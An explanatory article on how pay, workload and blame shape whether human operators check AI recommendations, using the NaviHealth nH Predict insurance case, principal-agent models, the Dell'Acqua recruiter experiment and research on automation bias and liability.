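# Aligning the incentives of people who work alongside AI decision systems

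## What does it mean for an operator's incentives to conflict with the system's goal?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people keep a person in the process who can accept, change or reject what the software proposes. For example, a judge may see a risk score before ruling on a defendant, and a store manager may adjust an automatic order. How well they use that power depends partly on their skill, time and information, and partly on what they stand to gain or lose. Aligning their incentives means arranging pay, accountability and the division of decisions so that their interests lead them towards the outcome that person and machine should produce together. The problem is older than AI, and economists developed much of the theory with salespeople, machine repairmen and schoolteachers in mind.

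Health insurance provides a well-documented case. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people, pay for nursing-home care after a hospital stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described how NaviHealth, a company that the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, helped decide when to stop those payments. A program named nH Predict compared each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and estimated the length of stay. For an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. A case manager then gathered the medical records and either pressed for more days or recommended ending payment. A company physician made the final decision.

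The case manager and the physician are both operators, people who work with an AI system and can accept, change or reject what it proposes. NaviHealth is the principal, the party that sets an operator's task and rewards. The system-wide goal is the outcome that person and machine are there to produce together. Here, the goal is for patients to receive the care Medicare's rules entitle them to, without anyone paying for days a patient does not need. An override is an operator's decision to go against the AI's recommendation, such as requesting a fourth week when the program estimated 17 days.

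Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show how the operator's interest conflicted with that goal. In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the program projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to under 1%. The company calculated the figure over a whole caseload, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay 101. Former case managers said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. UnitedHealth denied giving employees incentives to deny care with the tool, and NaviHealth said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. The documents establish that the target existed, but the evidence of how often it changed decisions comes from a few former employees.

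### What operators do

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy that sorts people by position. They are in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they monitor and step in on exceptions, and over the loop if they set objectives and review aggregate performance. Someone over the loop is closer to a principal than to an operator. Sorting operators by what they contribute is more useful for questions of motive, because low effort looks different in each role.

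An operator who decides with advice, like the judge with a risk score, still makes the decision, and one who puts in little effort just repeats the score. An operator who approves outputs receives a finished answer and signs or corrects it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants this second role. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on two sets of 41 AI-graded test answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating.

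Supervising automated control is different again, since the machine acts unless somebody stops it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, some operators rate outputs that developers use to train an AI system. Their ratings affect many later cases rather than deciding a current one. People can do this work without knowing it. According to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), the models behind insurance tools learn from which outputs their users accept.

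NaviHealth's case managers had a role somewhere between making decisions with a system's advice and approving its outputs. One person can also hold two roles that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them.

### The principal-agent model

Economists analyse such relationships with the principal-agent model. The "agent" is the person who does the work, here the operator, not a piece of software. In the version presented in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the principal first announces a payment rule s. The operator then chooses a level of effort e, which the principal cannot see. The result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck and measurement error. The principal sees x, pays the operator s(x) and keeps x − s(x). The operator's satisfaction is u(s(x))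 − c(e), the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort. The principal looks for the best rule under which the operator prefers the intended effort to any other and prefers the job to the alternatives.

The results come from two gaps in what the principal knows. The first is hidden effort, the care or checking that the principal cannot observe and so cannot reward directly. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. The second is private information, which the operator has about a case but the principal or the AI lacks. A case manager who asks for another week may have noticed something about the patient or may want to avoid an argument with the family, and head office cannot easily tell which.

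*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyses how hidden effort affects the way an operator should be paid. If the principal could observe the operator's action, a "forcing contract" that penalised every wrong action would solve the problem. Since she usually cannot, pay can depend only on what both sides observe, and the operator has to bear some risk for results that are partly luck. In the simplest linear version, the best share of measured output to pay the operator is α* = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the operator's dislike of risk, σ² the noise in the measure and c″ the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly, so incentives should be weaker when the measure is noisier. Holmström also proved that an additional signal that costs nothing to collect can improve the contract exactly when it carries information about the action that the result alone does not, however noisy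 the signal is.

An insurer can observe how many files a reviewer closes, how long each takes and how many denials are overturned on appeal. It cannot easily tell whether the reviewer read the nurse's notes attentively. Successful appeals are informative, and Mello and colleagues cite an overturn rate of nearly 82% for appeals in Medicare Advantage, but patients appeal only a small and unrepresentative fraction of denials.

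An AI assistant makes it harder to infer effort from results, because an operator can now submit acceptable work with no effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a 2026 paper on paying people who work with AI assistants, models the problem as follows. If the AI errs with probability p and an operator who exerts effort e catches an error with probability q(e), the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who never opens a file is still right in 95% of them. A correct answer is then weak evidence that anybody looked. The operator may also gain too little from looking to justify the effort, which the next section discusses.

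Most jobs also have several parts, and the parts compete for attention. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder, but it may also draw them away from curiosity, creative thinking and spoken and written expression, which the tests miss. Suppose a claims reviewer divides attention between closing files, which the insurer counts perfectly, and weighing the evidence, which it measures badly, and that an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other. If closing files pays better at the margin, all the attention goes there. To keep both tasks alive the principal must reward them at the same rate, and because one measure is poor, that common rate has to be low. With no measure of careful weighing at all, the best contract is a fixed wage. (The result depends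 on the operator being willing to do some work without a reward at the margin, which most professionals probably are.)

This limits the 1979 result to jobs with one task, where an informative signal is always worth having. In a job with several tasks, tying pay to an accurate measure of one of them can do harm. Cigna, another large US insurer, tracked every minute its staff doctors spent on coverage decisions. Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* quotes one of those doctors, Debby Day, who said her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. That is one employee's account, but it fits the pattern the model predicts.

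### Why the principal cannot simply give orders

A principal can't always avoid the incentive problem by telling operators what to do, because the law sometimes requires a person's own judgement, which a dictated answer doesn't provide. In 1987 a US judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily therapy. Since 2024 Medicare has barred private plans from denying care with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and Mello and colleagues note that many plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems.

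Another obstacle is that effort is hard to observe. If operators are told to review each file carefully and don't, they leave little evidence, because a signature looks the same after ten seconds of review as after an hour. In courts and public agencies, the people who choose an algorithm are also often not the ones who use it to decide cases.

Conflicting incentives can also defeat the purpose of employing an operator. Amber Lynch, a former NaviHealth case manager, listed things that could upset an estimate after the program had made it: a flare-up of another illness, pneumonia caught in hospital, or Covid. She could learn of these by speaking to the patient or the nursing home. An insurer that forces case managers to agree with the estimate wastes this knowledge while still paying their salaries. Apart from the legal value of their signatures, it would do as well to let the program decide.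 *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. A 1% tolerance around the prediction comes close to that, if managers enforced it as their former staff say.

### Could not, did not know, had no reason to

Operators can make bad decisions even when their motives are good. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. This section treats power and self-control as one condition, so an operator can fail in three ways: they could not do better, did not know better, or had no reason to do better.

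All of these appear in the claims case. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a recent week, and told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to handle every file properly. Other staff asked for more days for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, but the physicians above them refused. A bonus for correct decisions would not have given the case manager more time or the other staff more authority. In the principal-agent model, tying pay to results the operator cannot influence only adds risk, and the principal ultimately bears the cost.

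An operator can also fail to serve the system's goal out of ignorance rather than conflicting incentives. Mello and colleagues found that some administrative staff who prepare insurance requests at Stanford Health Care had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it goes wrong. They also worry about physicians who base their view of a file on an AI-written summary. Training would help the staff, and the physicians need the full record without the summary's slant.

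The last case manager has the notes and the time to write the request, and can see that the patient is not ready, but lets the stay end because another extension would hurt the month's figures. This is the only one of these cases in which changing the rewards would change the decision. A fair test is to ask whether the decision would change if the operator's time, information and authority stayed the same and only what the operator stood to gain or lose changed.

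The test is harder to apply to real cases because motivation and knowledge can affect each other. Sterz and colleagues list motivation among the things that sustain an operator's knowledge, since a person with no reason to care will not try to find out. An operator who did not know something may therefore have had no reason to ask. The reverse also seems likely, since a reviewer who has never had time to read the files may stop wanting to.

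The usual terms for operators' mistakes don't specify the cause. Overreliance means following the AI when the operator's own judgement would have been better, and underreliance means rejecting the AI's output when it was better. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, so this behaviour can come from a sensible reading of one's incentives, although psychologists usually treat it as a quirk of cognition. Motives can also produce underreliance, as some operators in badly designed jobs may overwrite outputs to feel needed.

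### Agreeing with the AI and serving the goal

How often operators agree with the AI is easy to count, but it is a useful measure of their work only to the extent that the AI's output tracks the system-wide goal. nH Predict estimated how long a patient would stay in a nursing home from how long similar patients had stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also reflects family support, the layout of the patient's home and the money available for further days. Some people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay, and a program trained on their records learns to predict those departures too, so even a perfect forecast of length of stay would not measure need. Mello and colleagues see a similar risk in tools trained on insurers' past decisions, which can treat old denials as evidence that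 denial was appropriate.

Overriding the AI is no better than following it as a measure of whether a case manager serves the system-wide goal. Nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients as long as possible, though most patients would rather be at home, and several former NaviHealth employees found the program helpful. A case manager who extended every stay would also fail that goal.

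The principal's own goal may be part of the problem. NaviHealth sold its services to insurers on the promise of shared savings, and executives of its parent company reported in a paper that savings averaged more than 20% per episode of care. If the former employees are right, NaviHealth's incentives were strong and moved staff towards what the company measured, so aligning case managers more closely with their employer would not have helped the patients.

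To judge an operator against the system-wide goal, someone other than the AI, the operator or a manager with a budget to meet has to rule on individual cases. Those rulings can be slow. It took more than a year for a federal judge to find that the woman with the shattered shoulder was owed over three weeks of care.

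## Why would a rational operator stop checking a good AI system?

Checking an AI system's output takes time and attention, and with a good system the check usually finds nothing. An operator who weighs that effort against what catching an error is worth to them may decide to stop checking, even if they know exactly how often the system is wrong. Several models formalize this comparison. In the simplest, the operator either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and works the case out alone.

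### Accepting a worse answer

This model comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), and *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) used it to explain overreliance. The operator sees a recommendation and a confidence score, which in the model equals the AI's true chance of being right, P_AI. A correct final answer earns the operator a reward γ and a wrong one incurs a penalty β, whoever produced it. Accepting the recommendation takes no effort, while solving the case alone takes effort worth λ and gives a correct answer with probability P_H.

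On average, accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β, which simplifies to P_AI(γ + β) − β. Solving is worth P_H(γ + β) − β − λ. The operator accepts if accepting is worth at least as much as solving. Cancelling the −β on both sides and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If solving took no effort, the operator would accept the AI's answer whenever the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Because solving does take effort, they will also accept answers from a somewhat less accurate AI. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1, solving takes effort worth 0.2, and the operator is right 85% of the time. Accepting is then the better choice whenever the AI's accuracy is above 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. If the AI is right 78% of the time, accepting earns 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 on average, while solving earns 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.50. The operator therefore gains by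 accepting the AI's answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong than their own.

This operator judges the AI correctly. Holstein and colleagues stress that people can rely too much on AI even with perfect information, so they focus on changing incentives rather than on training or better explanations. Higher stakes would help. With a reward and penalty of 10 each, the threshold for relying on the AI rises to 0.84, and the operator solves the case. Holstein and colleagues also tested a bonus for solving cases independently.

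Accepting the 78% answer is less clearly a failure. Bansal and colleagues applied the payoffs to the person and the AI as a team, and the team does better by accepting, because solving adds 0.14 in expected value but takes effort worth 0.2. Holstein and colleagues compare the two answers on accuracy alone, so they count the same choice as overreliance. Which reading is better depends on who bears the consequences of errors. Suppose a decision about a patient's care matters ten times as much to everyone it affects as it does to the claims reviewer. To serve the system-wide goal, the reviewer should solve the case whenever the AI is less than 84% accurate, but the reviewer does so only when it is less than 75% accurate. The reviewer's incentives therefore conflict with the goal when the AI's accuracy is between those two figures.

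In the model, the operator is equally accurate on every case and either ignores the AI or obeys it. Most operators have an easier option, which is to look over the AI's answer and redo it only if something seems wrong.

### Delegating with and without checks

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an operator who either does a task or delegates it to an AI. If the operator delegates, they choose how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to spend on verifying the output. The detection function φ(s) is the probability that this effort reveals an error, if there is one. It starts at zero and rises more slowly as effort increases, since a first look catches the obvious mistakes. An operator who finds an error redoes the task. If the AI is right with probability p_a and the operator with probability p_w, the probability that a delegated task ends with a correct result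 is p_a + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w.

The operator and the principal both gain from success, lose from failure and count the cost of the operator's work, but the principal has more at stake and counts only part of that cost. In the worked example of Huang and colleagues, the operator gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the principal gains 14 or loses 12 and counts 30% of the operator's costs. The AI is right 65% of the time and the operator 75%. Full verification costs 1, and doing the task costs 5 × (1 − execution efficiency), where execution efficiency measures how easily the operator does the work. Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the thresholds visible, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size.

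Suppose an operator has an execution efficiency of 0.5, and doing the task reduces their payoff by 2.5. Success is worth 14 more to them than failure, so doing the task yields 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating without any check yields 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1, so the operator gains by delegating. But this switch lowers the value of the work to the principal from 6.75 to 4.9.

Whether this operator also checks depends on their verification ability α, which in the example runs from 0 to 1. The detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is effort, so the first small amount of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α. An error is present 35% of the time, and catching one is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, the expected value of a second attempt minus its cost. The initial return on checking is therefore 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit of effort, and each unit costs 1. Checking is worthwhile only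 if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 95% and nothing else changes, there is an error to find only 5% of the time. The first bit of checking then brings in 0.05 × 8 × 2α = 0.8α, so the ability needed to make checking worthwhile rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25. That is above the top of the ability scale, so no operator checks at all. Even the most able operator stops checking once the AI is right more than 93.75% of the time.

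The principal is still better off with the stronger AI, which is right 95% of the time unchecked, than with a person who is right 75% of the time. But the principal would like operators to keep checking. The same calculation with the principal's values shows that the principal wants checks from operators whose ability is above about 0.02 with the weaker AI and 0.16 with the stronger one. With the stronger AI, however, no operator checks, even though it errs in 5% of cases.

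Operators in this model change their behaviour abruptly because the payoff is proportional to the share of tasks they delegate. If delegating one task is worth it, so is delegating all of them, and a slight change in the AI or in the operator's skill can move someone from doing every task to doing none. An operator who switches from doing the task to delegating with checks also jumps from no verification to a substantial amount. Between unchecked and checked delegation, verification effort instead rises gradually from zero. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegation becomes more burdensome as an operator delegates more. Some operators then delegate only part of their work, and the switch is smoother.

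A better AI can therefore make results worse. Consider an operator who works efficiently (0.8, so the task takes 1.0 in effort) but checks poorly (α = 0.1). If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating without checking would save 1.0 in effort but lose 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 in results, so the operator does the work and is right 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating still saves 1.0 but loses only 0.7, so the operator delegates without checking and accuracy drops from 75% to 70%.

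To show how the model could use real data, Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases (45%). With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases (39%) and spent about a third less time per case. The AI alone matched the experts in 37% of cases. This matches the pattern the theory describes, but the clinician's accuracy with and without the AI differed by only two cases.

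*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search and calculates how long a sensible operator would keep at it. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but takes up 600 minutes of someone's time if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, an operator who knows how often the AI errs lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, regardless of how good the AI is. When the AI improves, the operator checks for less time and finishes sooner, but the finished work is no more accurate.

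Lijo's operator counts all 600 minutes lost to an escaped error, although Lijo notes that someone else often loses that time. If the operator loses only 60 minutes to an escaped error, the threshold for checking becomes 5/(60 − 10) = 10%, and the operator doesn't check a system that is wrong in 8% of its drafts.

All these operators know the AI's error rate, which is a demanding assumption. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident the error rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors. An operator who stops after a few dozen good outputs may be right to stop, but hasn't established that checking is no longer worthwhile.

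### The recruiter experiment

The best-known experiment on this question is an early one, from 2022, and used prediction models rather than today's AI assistants. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good. The AI supplies a signal between 0 and 1, which is pure noise when the precision parameter a is 1 and approaches certainty as a grows. The recruiter uses the signal to work out the probability that the candidate is good. They can decide on that basis or study the file, which always reveals the truth in the model but reduces their payoff by C. A correct decision is worth 1, so studying the file yields 1 − C. The recruiter therefore studies it only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

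Dell'Acqua proves that a more precise AI can make the combined decisions of the recruiter and the AI less accurate. The recruiter is always right when the AI is useless, because they study every file, and when it is perfect, because they can rely on it without studying any. Between these extremes, some of the AI's signals are strong enough for the recruiter to skip the file, and a few of those decisions are wrong.

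Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. At a = 2, the AI alone would be right 75% of the time, the recruiter studies 80% of the files, and 99% of the decisions are correct. At a = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter studies only 41% of the files and accuracy falls to 98.4%. The loss is small because the recruiter never skips a file when the risk of a mistake is greater than C. The result also depends on the assumption that studying a file always leads to the correct decision. Dell'Acqua assumes this for simplicity and expects the effect to hold without it.

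For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. He paid their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés and decided whom to interview for a software engineering job, considering only mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer.

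Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was almost always right, or none. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. The recruiters judged four résumés alone, and those with an AI practised with it on eight more, with feedback after each decision. His main analysis covers the remaining 32 résumés and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For the groups with an AI, the figures in the table are the average of the group without one plus the estimated effect of each AI.

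| AI the recruiter received | Share of recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were correct one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a score that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each résumé, although they opened about as many sections of it.

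The AI's effect seemed to depend on the recruiter's experience. Among recruiters who reported considerable experience in hiring, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 among the rest. With the near-perfect AI, the experienced recruiters improved less than the others, by 10.9 points compared with 16.8. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was weak but hurt when it was excellent. The groups were small, and neither gap is much larger than its statistical uncertainty.

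The time data only partly fit the theory. In the model, a recruiter with a useless AI studies the most files, so recruiters with no AI should have worked hardest. Instead, they spent about as long per résumé as those with the 85% AI. The group with the 75% AI spent an extra ten seconds, so the result is better described as the weaker AI increasing effort than as the better AI reducing it. Recruiters may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the weaker AI. Those with the near-perfect AI also rejected 15% of its recommendations, even though they had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, and lost part of their bonus as a result. An operator who only wanted to save effort and earn the bonus would have accepted every recommendation.

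Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85%-accurate AI would have done better without the recruiters, whose interventions lowered its accuracy to about 74%. This also undermines the link between the experiment and the theorem, which assumes that a careful look always finds the right answer. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, less often than either imperfect AI, so by the acceptance rule they should have followed both.

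Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions. Recruiters read that the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some". These descriptions may have changed behaviour more than the percentages did. He suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

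Nobody appears to have published a direct replication since, although the HBS AI Institute at Harvard still presents the study as foundational research. The task was also artificial, since no applicant got or lost a job, and the recruiters had little information about each one and were told to ignore everything except mathematics. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people spend less time on a case when they believe the AI is more accurate, but only weak evidence that a better AI leads to worse decisions.

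### Missing errors while trying to find them

Psychologists who study automation explain missed errors without assuming that the operator decided to save effort. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and practice does not eliminate it. On this account, automation bias comes largely from how people distribute limited attention. For example, a nurse watching a reliable monitor and three patients may neglect the monitor without choosing to.

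People also cannot sustain efficient attention for hours, and they get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators. As an AI system improves, its errors become this kind of signal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking a very accurate system can become more costly as it improves.

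*Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Some laboratory results are hard to explain by effort alone. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, as the effort models predict. But even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. Low motivation is not an obvious explanation, because people who know that a system often fails have good reason to watch it. However, doing the task by hand may also provide information that monitoring does not.

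The same paper defines complacency as monitoring less than some proper standard, with worse performance as a result. Applying that definition requires deciding how much monitoring is proper. An operator who checks as often as the stakes justify will still miss some errors, so a missed error does not by itself show complacency.

Recent work has moved away from attributing automation bias to a single cause. A 2025 review of 35 studies, which Longterm Wiki summarises, attributes it to several interacting factors, including expertise, knowledge of AI and differences in how people think. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that researchers who checked published papers with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than those without it. The AI-assisted researchers may have checked less, or they may have looked at the errors without noticing them, and the result fits both explanations.

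### Which observations would tell the two apart

Under either account, operators miss a larger share of errors as an AI system improves, so demonstrating that pattern again would do little to show which account is right. A better test, as with lack of time or information, is to change only the operator's rewards. If operators have been saving effort, higher pay for correct answers should make them check more and miss fewer errors. It should have little effect on operators who were already trying.

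Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling operators the true error rate as ways to distinguish those who trust an AI too much from those who sensibly check little. He tested an AI reviewer, rather than people, by changing the error rate he gave it. When that rate was ten times too low, the reviewer let a wrong number through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when the rate was correct.

A sharper test would make errors both rarer and more valuable to catch. In Huang and colleagues' example, raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 95% makes errors seven times rarer. If catching one were also worth seven times as much, 56 instead of 8, the bar for checking would return to 1/(0.05 × 56 × 2), or about 0.18, and a rational operator would check exactly as much as before. If operators in such an experiment still missed a larger share of the errors, rarity itself would be the likely cause.

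It would also help to record what operators look at. This would distinguish operators who never opened the evidence, whether by choice or for lack of time, from those who opened the right page but approved the wrong figure through inattention or lack of skill. Clicks alone are a poor record of checking. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study opened similar numbers of sections whichever of the two imperfect AIs they used, but spent very different amounts of time on them.

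If operators miss more errors later in the day or several hours into a shift, while rewards stay constant, the natural explanation is fading attention, although tired operators may also choose to check less because checking takes more effort. The recruiter experiment was too short to show such a decline, because 32 résumés at 20 seconds each take about 11 minutes. Giving operators a second task does less to separate the two accounts, because it both divides their attention and gives them something more rewarding to do than check, so both accounts predict more missed errors.

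People's own reports fit the effort account fairly well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents, which are software that carries out many steps with little human input. Participants said that how carefully they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became more careful after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". However, people may describe a lapse as a choice afterwards.

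People in experiments also respond to error rates. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. This shows that people adjust whether they use an AI, which is not quite the same as adjusting how carefully they check it.

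Both accounts can be true of the same operator. Poor attention lowers verification ability, which reduces the return on effort in the model of Huang and colleagues. Suppose an operator's ability falls from 0.3 to 0.15 over a long shift, while the AI is still right 65% of the time. Their ability is now below the 0.18 threshold, so it becomes rational to stop checking. A higher reward for catching errors could make checking rational again, but so could a shorter shift.

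## How do blame and liability change what operators do with AI advice?

In the models of effort above, operators face the same penalty for a wrong answer whether it came from the AI or from their own work. Employers, courts and colleagues rarely treat the two alike. A doctor who misses an illness after dismissing a warning from the software has more to explain than one who misses it when the software did too, and a doctor who always agrees with the software may have to explain that as well. These differences can change operators' decisions even when checking the AI's advice takes no effort.

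### A penalty for being wrong against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an operator, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe action (ordering a test) and a risky one (skipping it). A needless test carries a loss of c_I and a missed illness a loss of c_II, and the principal and the doctor agree on both figures. But the doctor also suffers a personal loss, Δ, when a decision against the recommendation turns out to be wrong. The table gives the doctor's losses. The principal's are the same without the Δs.

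| What happens | AI recommended the test | AI recommended no test |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the test, patient is healthy | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| Doctor skips the test, patient is ill | c_II + Δ_II | c_II |
| Doctor makes the right choice | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything the doctor knows, including the recommendation. If the AI recommends the test, skipping it costs the doctor p(c_II + Δ_II) on average and ordering it costs (1 − p)c_I. The doctor therefore skips the test only if

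p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose a needless test is a loss of 1, a missed illness is a loss of 4, and Δ_II is 5. The principal wants a test for every patient whose risk is above 20%. Once the AI has recommended a test, a missed illness is a loss of 4 + 5 = 9 for the doctor, who therefore orders a test for every patient whose risk is above 10%. For a patient whose risk is 15%, the principal's expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 without the test and 0.85 with it, so the principal would skip it. The doctor's expected loss is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 without the test and 0.85 with it, so the doctor orders it.

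The AI may have estimated this patient's risk at 30% from the records, and the doctor may have lowered that estimate to 15% after an examination. The penalty keeps what the doctor learned in the examination from affecting the decision.

The penalty can change decisions even if the recommendation contains no information. If the software tosses a coin and the doctor knows it, the patient's risk stays at 15% whatever the software recommends. The doctor still orders the test when the coin comes up "test", because ignoring the recommendation would be hard to defend if the patient turned out to be ill. The principal's average loss on such patients rises from 0.60 without the software to 0.725 with it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove a more general version: when the penalties are heavy and the operator knows much more than the AI, every possible way of giving recommendations can be worse than giving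 none. One of their remedies is to withhold some recommendations. This kind of penalty distorts uncertain cases most, because an operator who is certain of the answer doesn't expect to be penalized.

If the AI recommends no test, the threshold rises instead, to (c_I + Δ_I)/(c_I + c_II + Δ_I). McLaughlin and Spiess expect Δ_I to be the smaller penalty in many jobs, because a needless test may annoy an insurer but seldom leads to a lawsuit.

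There are two proposed explanations for Δ. The first is institutional. Bad outcomes trigger audits and lawsuits, where a decision against a recommendation is harder to defend. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, with the recommendation as the point of comparison. Someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains would behave as if Δ_II were 1.25 × 4 = 5, even without any threat of punishment. A hospital can promise not to punish reasonable overrides, but the promise would do little for a doctor whose reluctance comes from loss aversion.

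The penalty can also improve decisions. If a doctor gives a missed illness a weight of only 1, their threshold is 50%, far above the principal's 20%. A Δ_II of 3 lowers it to 1/(1 + 1 + 3) = 20%, at least when the AI recommends a test. This possibility, which McLaughlin and Spiess mention briefly, is the theoretical case for using blame as an incentive.

Blame need not favour agreeing with the AI. Suppose people also blame the doctor for trusting the software when it wrongly recommends no test, and the penalty is again 5. The threshold is then 10% under either recommendation. The doctor no longer has a personal reason to agree with the software, but orders too many tests whatever it recommends. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI in psychiatry, feared both kinds of blame. One expected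 that a psychiatrist who trusted the software would still be at fault if the patient died, and others worried about their legal position when they disagreed with it.

### What jurors hold against a doctor

Legal scholars used to expect malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts compare a doctor's treatment with standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on US adults who could serve as jurors. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer and an AI system that recommended either a standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tobia and colleagues analysed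 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

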